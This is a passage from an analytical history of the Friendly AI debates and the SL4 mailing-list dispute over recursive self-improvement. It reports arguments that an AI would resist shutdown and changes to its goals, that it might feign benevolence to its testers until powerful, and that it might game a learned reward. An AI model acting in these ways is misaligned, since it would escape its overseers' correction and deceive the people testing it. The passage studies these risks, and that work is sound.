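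Giving each person their own extrapolated wish would avoid the tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because a collective process could vote to become an individual one, but separate individual processes could never change the rules between them. He also worried that an AI that consulted only a six-month-old's mind might turn the infant into something other than a human adult, since nothing in that mind specifies that it should become one.

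Someone must still decide who belongs to the collective. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans now alive and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees. Mahoney objected on SL4 in October 2009 that the proposal does not define "human", and that there are only culturally based opinions on whether embryos, people in terminal comas and future hybrids of humans and software count. The collective cannot vote on its own membership before it exists, so the programmers would have to make at least this moral choice themselves.

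Goertzel, another critic, proposed a rival principle, "Voluntary Joyous Growth", in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), he called ideas like Yudkowsky's "highly science-fictional". He thought the exercise was irrelevant because he suspected that by the time anyone could build the extrapolator, humanity would have handed power over the universe to its creations or realised that it never had any. Hibbard found the theory clearer than the Institute's earlier guidelines but complained that it still discounted politics before the Singularity. His complaint was reasonable, because whoever controls the project decides whether to run the extrapolation at all.

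Yudkowsky regarded most arguments about the outcome as a distraction from the technical work. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about it on SL4 would first have to donate to the Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

### Technical and philosophical failure

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which appeared in 2008. He called the chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and wanted people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead.

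Yudkowsky opened with a warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. One common mistake, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, was to assume that a powerful AI will do whatever it can do. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but would do so only if it wanted to. Possible minds vary enormously, so the outcome depends on which one the builders choose. They might have little time to correct a bad choice if the AI's intelligence rose suddenly.

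Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failures from technical ones. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, so even success helps nobody. His example was an AI programmed to bring about a favourite political system, such as communism. Many early communists sincerely expected communism to make people happier, but this was a prediction that evidence could overturn. Only the wish for people to be happier was a value. An AI with communism as its final goal would have no reason to stop when it found that people were miserable, whereas an AI with the goal of making people happier could try other means.

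In a technical failure, the code does not do what its builders think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network correctly classified every photograph the researchers had held back for testing, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

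### Hibbard and the smiling faces

The chapter also criticised a proposal that Hibbard had published in a journal in 2001. He wanted to build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would be trained by reinforcement learning, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

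In a reply on SL4 on 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and that any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. He also said he had replaced the proposal in 2004 with one in which the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with agreement from humans as the reward for getting it right.

The next day Yudkowsky answered that the problem applied to this way of training in general. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they do not count. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles will outweigh its trainers' frantic frowns. More intelligence would not help, he wrote, because "the AI *is* the code" and does not read that code and hand it back if the code seems to do the wrong thing.

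Yudkowsky explained this better on 12 June, when he distinguished between telling things apart and sorting them the way someone wants. Suppose the trainers label three human smiles as positive examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones. Later the AI comes across some smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen examples, and so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces. The AI can see every difference between a smiley face and a person, but it can't learn from the new pictures which rule its trainers had in mind. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Army might equally have wanted a weather detector and been dismayed to get a tank detector. He added that this line of thought leads to Coherent Extrapolated Volition if one asks how the trainers would have labelled the original pictures had they known more.

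Hibbard was not persuaded. On 15 June he wrote that reinforcement learning is a general framework rather than a particular algorithm, so the failure of one network proved little. He argued that people broadly agree about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if rewarded for doing so. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed an AI that was intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to recognise a face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of being "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth".

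Hibbard had some reason to feel misdescribed. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the difference, and he kept the 2001 passage partly because outsiders could follow it more easily than anything in the 2004 paper. He offered to mention the later paper in a footnote. But the charge of inconsistency fails, because an AI could know exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue what its training had taught it to pursue. Rewarding it for agreeing with humans leaves a similar problem, since it might come to value the signs of agreement, such as the molecular loudspeakers Yudkowsky imagined chirping "Yes! Good job!"

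Yudkowsky also claimed too much. He told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world, but his example shows that a set of labels does not determine which goal an AI will learn, not that the AI will learn a disastrous one. He retold the dispute in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, and did not change his position.

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and frequent contributor to SL4, later defended something close to Hibbard's position. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he argued that the AIs in such stories are too logically incoherent to be plausible, and that a real AI would probably notice the fault in its design and repair itself. But it would need a motive for the repair, and an AI that judges repairs by its present goals may see no fault.

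### Why an AI would protect its goals

In a talk in November 2007 and in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the general argument that an AI would defend its goals. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will appear in a sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

Omohundro began with the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. A system that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles, burning petrol for no benefit. A theorem from economics shows that an agent avoids all such losses only if it acts as though it had a utility function, a numerical ranking of possible futures, and chose whatever gave the highest expected score. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving system would tend to give itself an explicit utility function.

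Suppose the system considers replacing its utility function *U* with another, *V*. It can evaluate the change only by *U*. Let *a* be the plan that does best by *U*, and *b* the plan it would follow if it had *V*. The expected value of *U* is, by definition, at least as high under *a* as under *b*, and it is usually higher, so the system keeps *U*. Omohundro compared this to someone deciding whether to try crack. The future addict might be blissful, but the person deciding judges that life by their present values. He allowed for a few obscure exceptions, such as utility functions that refer to themselves.

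By the same reasoning, an AI has a motive to stay switched on. Omohundro imagined a machine whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It can't win any more games if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent them from doing so, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

Yudkowsky had already argued in 2001 that an AI would try to preserve its goals, whether good or bad. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) saw this as a reason for hope. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and a Friendly AI would likewise refuse to become unfriendly. But Gandhi has to know what the pill does. The AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code and foresee the effect of each well enough to avoid a catastrophic one.

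Loosemore, by contrast, assumed in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005) that a seed AI would need a motivational system underneath its intelligence, with curiosity as the default. A passage quoted in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* distinguishes this system from the AI's immediate stack of goals. Such an AI might have no single utility function to protect. Omohundro expected such a system to acquire one as it removed its own inconsistencies, but consistency does not determine which one. He gave this as a reason for designers to choose the utility function before the system did.

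### Hanson's case for testing

In *Friendly Projects vs. Products* (5 December 2008), Hanson distinguished conflict between the people racing to build AI from the danger that an AI would rebel against its makers. Yudkowsky said his concern was rebellion. Hanson replied that the main problem would then be project leaders who underestimated that danger. If all the leaders took it seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values, and slow development enough to keep track of it. He thought prediction markets might do more to produce agreement about the risk than advertising a technical solution.

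Yudkowsky told him that this was "not going to work" because an AI would have to carry out a billion modifications in sequence without altering its final values, and a single missing or distorted value could turn a utopia into a dystopia. He gave no calculation, but a simple one is possible. If each modification has the same independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's values, and nothing repairs the damage, the values survive *n* modifications with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion modifications, *p* can be no more than about one in ten billion. Testers who saw no failures in a million modifications could conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* was below about three in a million. If *p* were that high, a billion modifications would produce about 3,000 failures.

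The assumption that nothing repairs the damage is a strong one. Omohundro's argument implies that an AI whose values were still mostly intact would want to find and undo a harmful change. Slower development would also leave fewer modifications between tests, which was part of Hanson's idea.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that the context is "not i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). A test predicts a system's later performance if the later cases come from the same source as the test cases. The tank network passed its test because the test photographs had the same weather as the training photographs. An AI near human level cannot overpower its makers but a far more intelligent one can, so an AI's good behaviour in the laboratory may not continue once it becomes far more intelligent.

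An AI might also deceive the people testing it. Mahoney argued in 2009 that nobody can test an AI for friendliness without already knowing that it isn't lying. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it and prevent it from pursuing its goals.

Hanson asked for more on why tests at near-human levels would show "nothing useful" about an AI's values later on. He also asked why it was not enough to convince other developers that the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky said, since they would then help solve it and hold off until it was solved. His questions deserved an answer, but they are the last comment on the post in the 2013 book of the debate. Yudkowsky had given good reasons to think that passing a test does not prove an AI safe, but a failed test would still be very informative, and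 so would a long series of tests on gradually stronger systems.

How long that series could be depends on the speed of takeoff. According to Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, Goertzel had identified speed as a key difference in an earlier quarrel between Hibbard and the Institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel later complained that he had never seen a clear argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably end in disaster. When he tried to construct one himself, he found that it depended on a hard takeoff.

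### From Friendly AI to alignment

Yudkowsky was still using the term in October 2013, when he spoke of describing "open problems in Friendly AI" in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). By then the term had reached a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. As quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, they presented Friendly AI as a matter of designing checks and balances for systems that keep changing. At the end of 2014 the Institute, by then called MIRI, published a research agenda about "aligning" superintelligence with human interests, and "alignment" gradually became the usual word. Burden and colleagues (2023) later described the alignment problem as a refinement of concerns found in *Frankenstein* and in Asimov's laws of robotics.

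Present practice resembles Hibbard's proposal more than Yudkowsky's. Developers commonly train a large neural network on text, collect people's judgements of its answers, and train another network to predict those judgements. They then use the predictions as rewards for the first network. If they optimize too strongly for these rewards, the system finds answers that score well but that people dislike, which is a mild version of the smiley faces. Developers collect fresh judgements, add written principles, and test and monitor the system, much as Hanson recommended, but they have no proof that its values would survive a billion modifications.

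Developers also understand only part of what happens inside these networks. Two days after his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected to building AI without understanding how it works. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he recalled telling an admirer of neural networks that, for all anyone could predict, such an AI might "go out and slaughter orphans". Current models have learned what people mean by happiness much better than the tank network learned what a tank is. Developers now worry less about whether a model has learned what they want than about whether it will act accordingly when nobody is checking.

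## The SL4 dispute over self-improvement without outside information

Most of the argument about Friendly AI assumed that a program could keep improving itself, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 15 June 2008 Mahoney asked SL4 whether anyone had shown that this was possible. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) wanted to see a simulated world whose inhabitants made themselves more intelligent.

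His conditions excluded most of the known examples. The agents could not be genetic algorithms, which randomly change copies of themselves and use a test chosen by the programmer to pick the survivors. They also could not receive outside information about how to improve. Five days later he added that a parent must have "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". So an agent has to know what it is trying to get better at and be able to tell whether it is succeeding.

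Mahoney argued that if self-improvement was possible, simple agents well below human intelligence should manage it inside a computer, up to the limits of the simulation. If nobody could build such a model, he saw little reason to believe that people were about to build the real thing. But simple agents may be too simple to improve themselves. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that there was a critical size below which machines could build only simpler machines and above which they could build more complex ones. If he was right, a failed toy model is poor evidence about whether a large system could improve itself.

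Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he argued that computers would probably match the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that adding hardware should then make a machine more intelligent. He also estimated that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits, so people should be able to understand their own code. A brain with that capacity could store the code a hundred times over, but this does not show that it could understand the code, since someone can memorise a page of machine code without knowing what it does.

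He gave four arguments against self-improvement without outside information: a program cannot output a more complex program, an agent cannot test an agent more intelligent than itself, nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200, and nobody had produced an example that did not rely on evolution.

### Whether a program can output a more complex one

The *algorithmic complexity* of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, because no program much shorter than the record prints it. Programs are texts, so they have a complexity too. Mahoney claimed that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself. This sounds right,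 because a program that prints another program is already a description of it.

On 22 June Peter de Blanc showed that the claim is false. He imagined a machine that outputs a copy of itself, identical except that the model number is one higher. Let *K* be the complexity of machine 1. The copies form an endless series of different machines, but only finitely many programs are *K* bits or shorter, so only finitely many machines can have a complexity of *K* or less. Some machine in the series must therefore exceed *K*. Let machine *N* be the first that does. Machine *N* − 1 has a complexity of at most *K*, so it outputs a machine more complex than itself.

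The complexity does increase, but only slightly. Anyone who has machine 1 and the number *n* can reconstruct machine *n* by running the copying process *n* − 1 times, so the complexity of machine *n* is at most about *K* + log₂ *n*, plus some small terms. A million copies add about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30. Most numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, so for most *n* the gain is close to this limit. The gain does not rise steadily with *n*, since machine 1,000,000 is easier to describe than machine 738,291.

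Mahoney proved a similar limit in a draft paper that September. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney showed that the complexity of the *n*th version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. He also listed the original claim among the obstacles to self-improvement, seven years after de Blanc refuted it.

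Thomas McCabe (2008), replying to de Blanc in the same thread, accepted the counterexample but thought it was irrelevant. He wrote that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's but can do vastly more thinking. Complexity also leaves out running time. A short program could find the perfect move in any chess position by working through every possible continuation, but this would take longer than the age of the universe. Given that much time, it could also print a table of all the perfect moves. A program that looked up its moves in the table would play perfectly and almost instantly, yet it would be hardly more complex than the slow program that printed the table.

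The limit applies to how much a program can come to know, not to how well or how quickly it uses what it knows. It also holds only if the program receives no outside information. McCabe cited the correct theorem, under which the complexity of an output can exceed that of the program by at most the complexity of the input plus a small constant. He added that the issue is moot because any real device receives enormously complex input.

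### Judging a more intelligent agent

Mahoney next argued that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy tried to prove the part about producing one. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. But this argument ignores how long the solution takes. A program might spend a year writing a successor that factors a large number in a second. In Yampolskiy's sense, the original program could already factor that number, but not in a second.

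The argument about testing fails wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets ordinary computers recover them from the product in any practical amount of time. A parent that cannot factor such numbers can still recognise a child that can. Mahoney raised this possibility himself on 20 June, with other examples such as proving theorems and finding a shorter program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. He then tried to turn it into a model of self-improvement.

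In Mahoney's first attempt, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. A modified copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Even without cheating, the agents may eventually solve chess completely and have no room left to improve. Factoring larger and larger numbers would avoid this ceiling, but Mahoney objected that "there are no provably hard problems". That is too sweeping, since computer scientists had already proved that chess on ever-larger boards is hard. But he was right about problems whose answers are easy to check. Nobody had proved any of those hard in the required sense, and doing so would show that P is not equal to NP, a famous open question in mathematics.

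Mahoney thought that even such a proof would not be enough. In *subset-sum*, the task is to find numbers in a set that add up to zero. The answer is obvious if the set contains both 5 and −5, and there is no solution if every number is positive. In a September message to the AGI list, Mahoney (2008) argued that more intelligent agents would find subtler shortcuts. Agents would have to get smarter to set puzzles without shortcuts, but the contest would reward them only for solving puzzles.

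These objections show only that endless improvement is not guaranteed, which is a weaker conclusion than Mahoney wanted. A long run of improvement needs only a test that better agents usually win. An agent also doesn't need great intelligence to set a good factoring puzzle, because it can pick two large primes at random and multiply them. A more serious difficulty is that factoring is a narrow skill. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program better at chess with one better at poker, and a self-improving AI would face the same problem with nearly every change it made.

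In Mahoney's last attempt, agents duel over puzzles whose solutions are easy to check and which may or may not be hard to solve. He suspected that it would fail because a modified child is usually less intelligent than its parent, and the duel would not detect this reliably enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one child in 1,000 is better than its parent, and that a worse child wins a duel by luck 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 children, about ten worse ones and at most one better one will replace their parents. If a child must instead win three duels in a row, and a better child wins each duel 60% of the time, a better child will succeed about 22% of the time and a worse child once in a million. Better replacements will then outnumber worse ones by about 200 to 1. Repeating a weak test can therefore make it reliable enough, provided that luck in one duel does not carry over to the next.

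The argument about IQs above 200 mostly concerns how IQ is measured. An IQ score ranks someone against other people, and on the usual scale only about one person in 77 billion would score above 200, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on. A factoring contest needs no such ranking. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician in the thread, thought he had shown approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. Contributors had suggested winning an election or producing a blockbuster film as tests. Mahoney replied that voters and cinema audiences are collectively more intelligent than any individual, and asked how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than its own. But audiences regularly recognise good films they could not have made.

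Armstrong also said he had found self-improvement without evolution in "dumb models". He admitted that they were crude and that the "big hole" was whether anything at or above human level could do the same. Mahoney would not count a model in which artificially crippled agents remove the handicap, unless the crippled agents could tell whether their offspring were free of it. Even then, he said, they could never surpass the original, uncrippled agent.

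### Code, data and the "illusion" of rewriting

On 14 September Mahoney told SL4 that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and the draft paper, which was meant to define RSI rigorously. In Yampolskiy's account of the definition, a goal is a function *G* that scores every possible output. A program has the goal if more time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Program *Q* improves on program *P* if both have the goal and *Q* scores higher at some time limit, with a further condition on longer limits. *P*₁ is an RSI program if it outputs *P*₂ when given the special input −1, *P*₂ outputs *P*₃ in the same way, and so on for ever, with each program improving on the one before.

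A program can satisfy this definition without any intelligence. Suppose the goal is to output as large a number as possible. Let program *n* output *t* + *n* when it has *t* steps to run, and let it respond to −1 by printing a copy of itself with *n* increased by one. Except under very short time limits, each program outputs a larger number than the one before. This is de Blanc's copying machine with the model number added to its output.

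The next day, a contributor who signed himself only as Denis objected in *A model of RSI* (2008) that "rewriting itself" is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs from one peg to another. A program that solves it keeps a changing list of remaining moves. Someone who mistook that list for the program would think the program was rewriting itself, but would be "watching the wrong program". He thought the most a program could gain by overwriting itself was the fixed amount of memory it occupied.

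The same trick works for any self-modifying program. Its instructions can be stored in a table, and a second program can look up each instruction and carry it out. The second program never changes, but together with the table it behaves exactly as the self-modifying program did. On 16 September, Mahoney conceded that under his definitions there was no difference between a program that rewrites itself and a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would be better if it had longer to run. A program that searches for larger and larger primes would be as good an example as any.

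Denis was right that self-improvement cannot be defined as rewriting code. In *Seed AI milestones* (2002), Yudkowsky had told Goertzel that modifying the contents of one's mind differs from modifying one's source code, but Denis's argument implies that this difference depends on where one draws the line between the two. *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes a similar point: AI programs often store their goals and some of their algorithms as data, so they might not need to rewrite any code to improve themselves. But some changes to the data make later changes easier to find, and others do not. Denis's argument does not address this difference, which is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion.

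A part that never changes can also limit a system's speed in practice. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, described a system in which every step of work passes through a part that the system can modify, with speed *m*, and a part that it cannot, with speed *n*. The whole runs at speed 1/(1/*n* + 1/*m*). If both parts start at 100 steps a second, the whole runs at 50, and no improvement to the modifiable part can take it beyond 100. Denis's unchanging program therefore avoids holding the system back only if it is fast.

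### What would count

In the message where he conceded, Mahoney asked how anyone could meaningfully define RSI and gave examples of what he had in mind.

| Might count as self-improvement | Does not count as RSI |
|---|---|
| Accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge | Machine learning |
| Books on how to write books | Human education |
| Computer-aided software engineering | Evolution |
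| Computer-aided design of faster computers | The development of language and culture |
| Genetic engineering of humans for larger brains | Economic development |

Mahoney said that the difference was outside information. Real self-improvement uses only information that was available at the start, and the agents know their goal and how to test their progress towards it. By this rule, most of the examples in the left-hand column fail. People who write books on writing learn from readers and from other people's books. Chip designers have to make a chip and measure it to be sure it works, and genetic engineers would have to wait for the children to grow up.

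Machine learning, on the other hand, sometimes passes. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, contrasts self-improvement with learning from input, and his example of self-improvement is a program that gets better at chess by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a standard example of machine learning, did this in 2017, starting with only the rules of chess. The two columns also overlap, since books on how to write books are part of culture and designing faster computers is part of economic development.

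Mahoney's explanation of the right-hand column suggests a better rule. He wrote that a teacher has different goals from a student. Evolution favours competitive fitness, while animals want to eat, have sex and not die. An economy produces a complex organisation that can support a large population, while the people in it want money. Under this rule, a change counts as self-improvement if those who bring it about want the improvement for themselves. The rule separates chip design from evolution, but it works less well for a student who wants to learn or an author who writes a manual for the royalties. It also depends on who the "self" is. A chip-design program does not decide to make faster chips, so only the program and its users together can be said to improve themselves.

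Denis returned to the subject on 12 October with a proposal that shows how restrictive the ban on outside information is. He described a general problem solver that finds the shortest program that fits the definition of a problem, converts it into one that can run with the available time and memory, and runs that. Self-improvement would then mean doing these things with fewer computing resources. However, no computer can find the shortest program in every case. Denis wanted to give the solver a "context", meaning knowledge of which problems actually occur, because he thought they were far fewer than the mathematically possible ones. Programmers could supply this knowledge at the start without breaking Mahoney's rule, but a program that had to discover it for itself would need outside information.

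### Models that need no evolution

Mahoney had put his question to three mailing lists by September 2008. He told the AGI list that, as far as he knew, nobody had a non-evolutionary model, whether mathematical, software, physical or biological. But *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had described a mathematical one five years earlier, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

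A Gödel machine starts with some ordinary method for working on its task, such as factoring a large number. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources that computing uses, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its goal, expressed as a utility function. It spends part of its time searching for a rewrite of its code and a proof that making the rewrite now would give higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the part that searches for proofs.

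Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite passes the test only if it beats that option, so it is worth making at once, and Schmidhuber could show that the machine will not get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This holds only relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search method.

The Gödel machine meets Mahoney's conditions. It has its own goal, evaluates its own rewrites, and needs no outside information about how to improve, although it can use observations. It also avoids the problem of testing a more intelligent successor, because it can check a proof about the successor without being able to do what the successor does. But nothing guarantees that a useful rewrite exists or that the machine will prove it useful in a reasonable time. The time a brute-force search takes grows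 exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber proposed a faster search for proofs that short programs can generate, but Yampolskiy still judged this kind of approach infeasible in practice. He also pointed to Löb's theorem, which implies that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. That makes it hard for a program to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

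Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, later offered a simpler definition. It starts with a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs with fixed probabilities, and a score for each program, where lower is better. The system runs its current program to generate a candidate. If the candidate scores lower, it replaces the current program, and the process repeats.

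One of Wang's examples has four programs, and the aim is to reach program 1. Program 3 generates each of the four with 25% probability, so running it repeatedly would produce program 1 after four steps on average. But program 3 may generate program 2 first, and program 2 generates program 1 with 75% probability. Switching to program 2 when it appears reduces the average to 8/3 steps, a very small case of a system getting better at improving itself. In simulations with up to about a million randomly generated programs, the number of steps grew only logarithmically with the number of programs.

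In these simulations, a program's score is the expected number of steps to the best program. Wang admitted that calculating the scores in advance takes longer than trying every program. The system improves quickly because this calculation, the hard part of the problem, has already been done. Wang suggested that a practical version could score each program by its performance on design tasks with checkable results, which again raises the question of whether success at such tasks is a good measure of general ability.

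### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers had argued over a version of this question for decades. Many dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program that tried had eventually stopped improving. Hall examined their case in 2007 and asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a learner can keep improving itself forever.

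Hall took the evidence against universality seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. A fast learner also needs a built-in bias about what to look for, and the stronger the bias, the less it can learn. As evidence for universality, evolution continued past single-celled life, where it might have been expected to stop. Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. An individual scientist has a poor memory, gets set in his ways and eventually dies, but science as a whole has replaced one theory with another and shows no sign of an upper limit. Hall argued that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

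Science depends on experiments, however, so Hall's best example would fail Mahoney's test. Mahoney's question remains unanswered, but the answer matters less, because an AI trying to improve itself would have no reason to cut itself off from the world, and science, the most successful known case of open-ended improvement, constantly takes in new information. Recent definitions often drop the restriction on outside information. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

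Experiments take time, and Hall expected a slower takeoff for related reasons. He thought that unlimited improvement would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". The guess about programmers now looks wrong, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well. But his point that turning a theory into working software takes time does not depend on that guess.

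Mahoney told the AGI list that the prospects for friendly AI depended on whether RSI was possible. If it was, someone had to make the seed AI friendly and keep its goal stable, which was very hard. If it was not, friendliness was impossible too, because intelligence would then be the product of a strictly evolutionary process. A third option is for people to design and test an AI's successors, as they do with other machines, even if the AI could never improve itself alone. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) accepts several of the difficulties Mahoney raised, including measuring intelligence and testing a successor, but argues that learning, combined with small improvements to hardware and code, could produce a mild form of superintelligence without recursion.

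A model that satisfied Mahoney would still not have shown that an explosion was likely. In February 2009 Hines asked people on SL4 to state their assumptions as equations, and offered several of his own. In one, a system's capability *c* grows at a rate proportional to *c*. In another, the rate is proportional to 1/*c*, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Both systems improve themselves forever without help. If both start at 1 and the constant of proportionality is 1, then after ten units of time the first has a capability of about 22,000 and the second about 4.6.

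## Recursion as a mind rewriting its own thinking

People on SL4 argued about programs that improve themselves without help, while Hanson was thinking about people who improve their own tools. In *Fund UberTool?* (12 November 2008), a post that he and Yudkowsky later included in their book, he pointed out that tools often help people make other tools. Better lathes lead to better drills, which lead to better lathes. Sometimes a group of tools improves rapidly in this way, but the burst usually runs out. Hanson counted no more than three bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

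Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for millions. It plans to use its tools mainly to improve those same tools, and to keep the results secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The next day Hanson gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built many of the tools he had described. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community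 of builders and users. He asked why anyone should fear that a small team of AIs would take over the world if nobody should have feared that Engelbart's team would.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI, unlike Engelbart's team, could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He developed this into a definition of recursion in *Recursion, Magic* (25 November) and *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December).

### The protected level

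Yudkowsky had already outlined the idea in June, when he applied the contrast between weak and strong self-improvement from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* to the history of life. He called an improver that stays the same, such as natural selection or the human brain, a "protected" level. Occasionally a small change to this level, such as sex in evolution or science in human thought, speeds everything up. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no protected level.

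Yudkowsky accepted that machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but thought this did not matter because they do not direct the search for improvements. The same reasoning could apply to the unchanging program in Denis's argument on SL4, which only carries out instructions from a table.

Hanson tested the idea against history. If changes to the protected level matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in growth. He listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought perhaps two fitted the theory. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar factors, although only the first involved a new kind of brain. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not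 help farmers much.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought to derive such predictions, and he doubted that growth measured the right thing. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy to be 20% better at hunting. It would replace the old kind, but the same land would then support fewer wolves. This is a good reason not to judge evolution by population, but it also leaves the theory with less evidence in its favour. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the protected level to speed things up if past changes had no clear connection with past accelerations. He added that an AI able to change its own design might be far from wise enough to change it usefully.

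### Cascades, cycles and insight

Before defining recursion, Yudkowsky described several other ways in which steady effort can produce sudden progress.

In a *cascade*, one development opens the way to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and these records led to writing. Farming also produced enough surplus food for some people to specialise. Yudkowsky guessed that a cascade had made humans so much more capable than chimpanzees. He suggested that getting better at understanding others might have helped our ancestors understand themselves, which then helped them develop language. He admitted that the fossil record could not confirm the order of these steps.

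In a *cycle*, the output of a process repeatedly becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rod pulled out far enough, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled 14 times, increasing about 16,000-fold.

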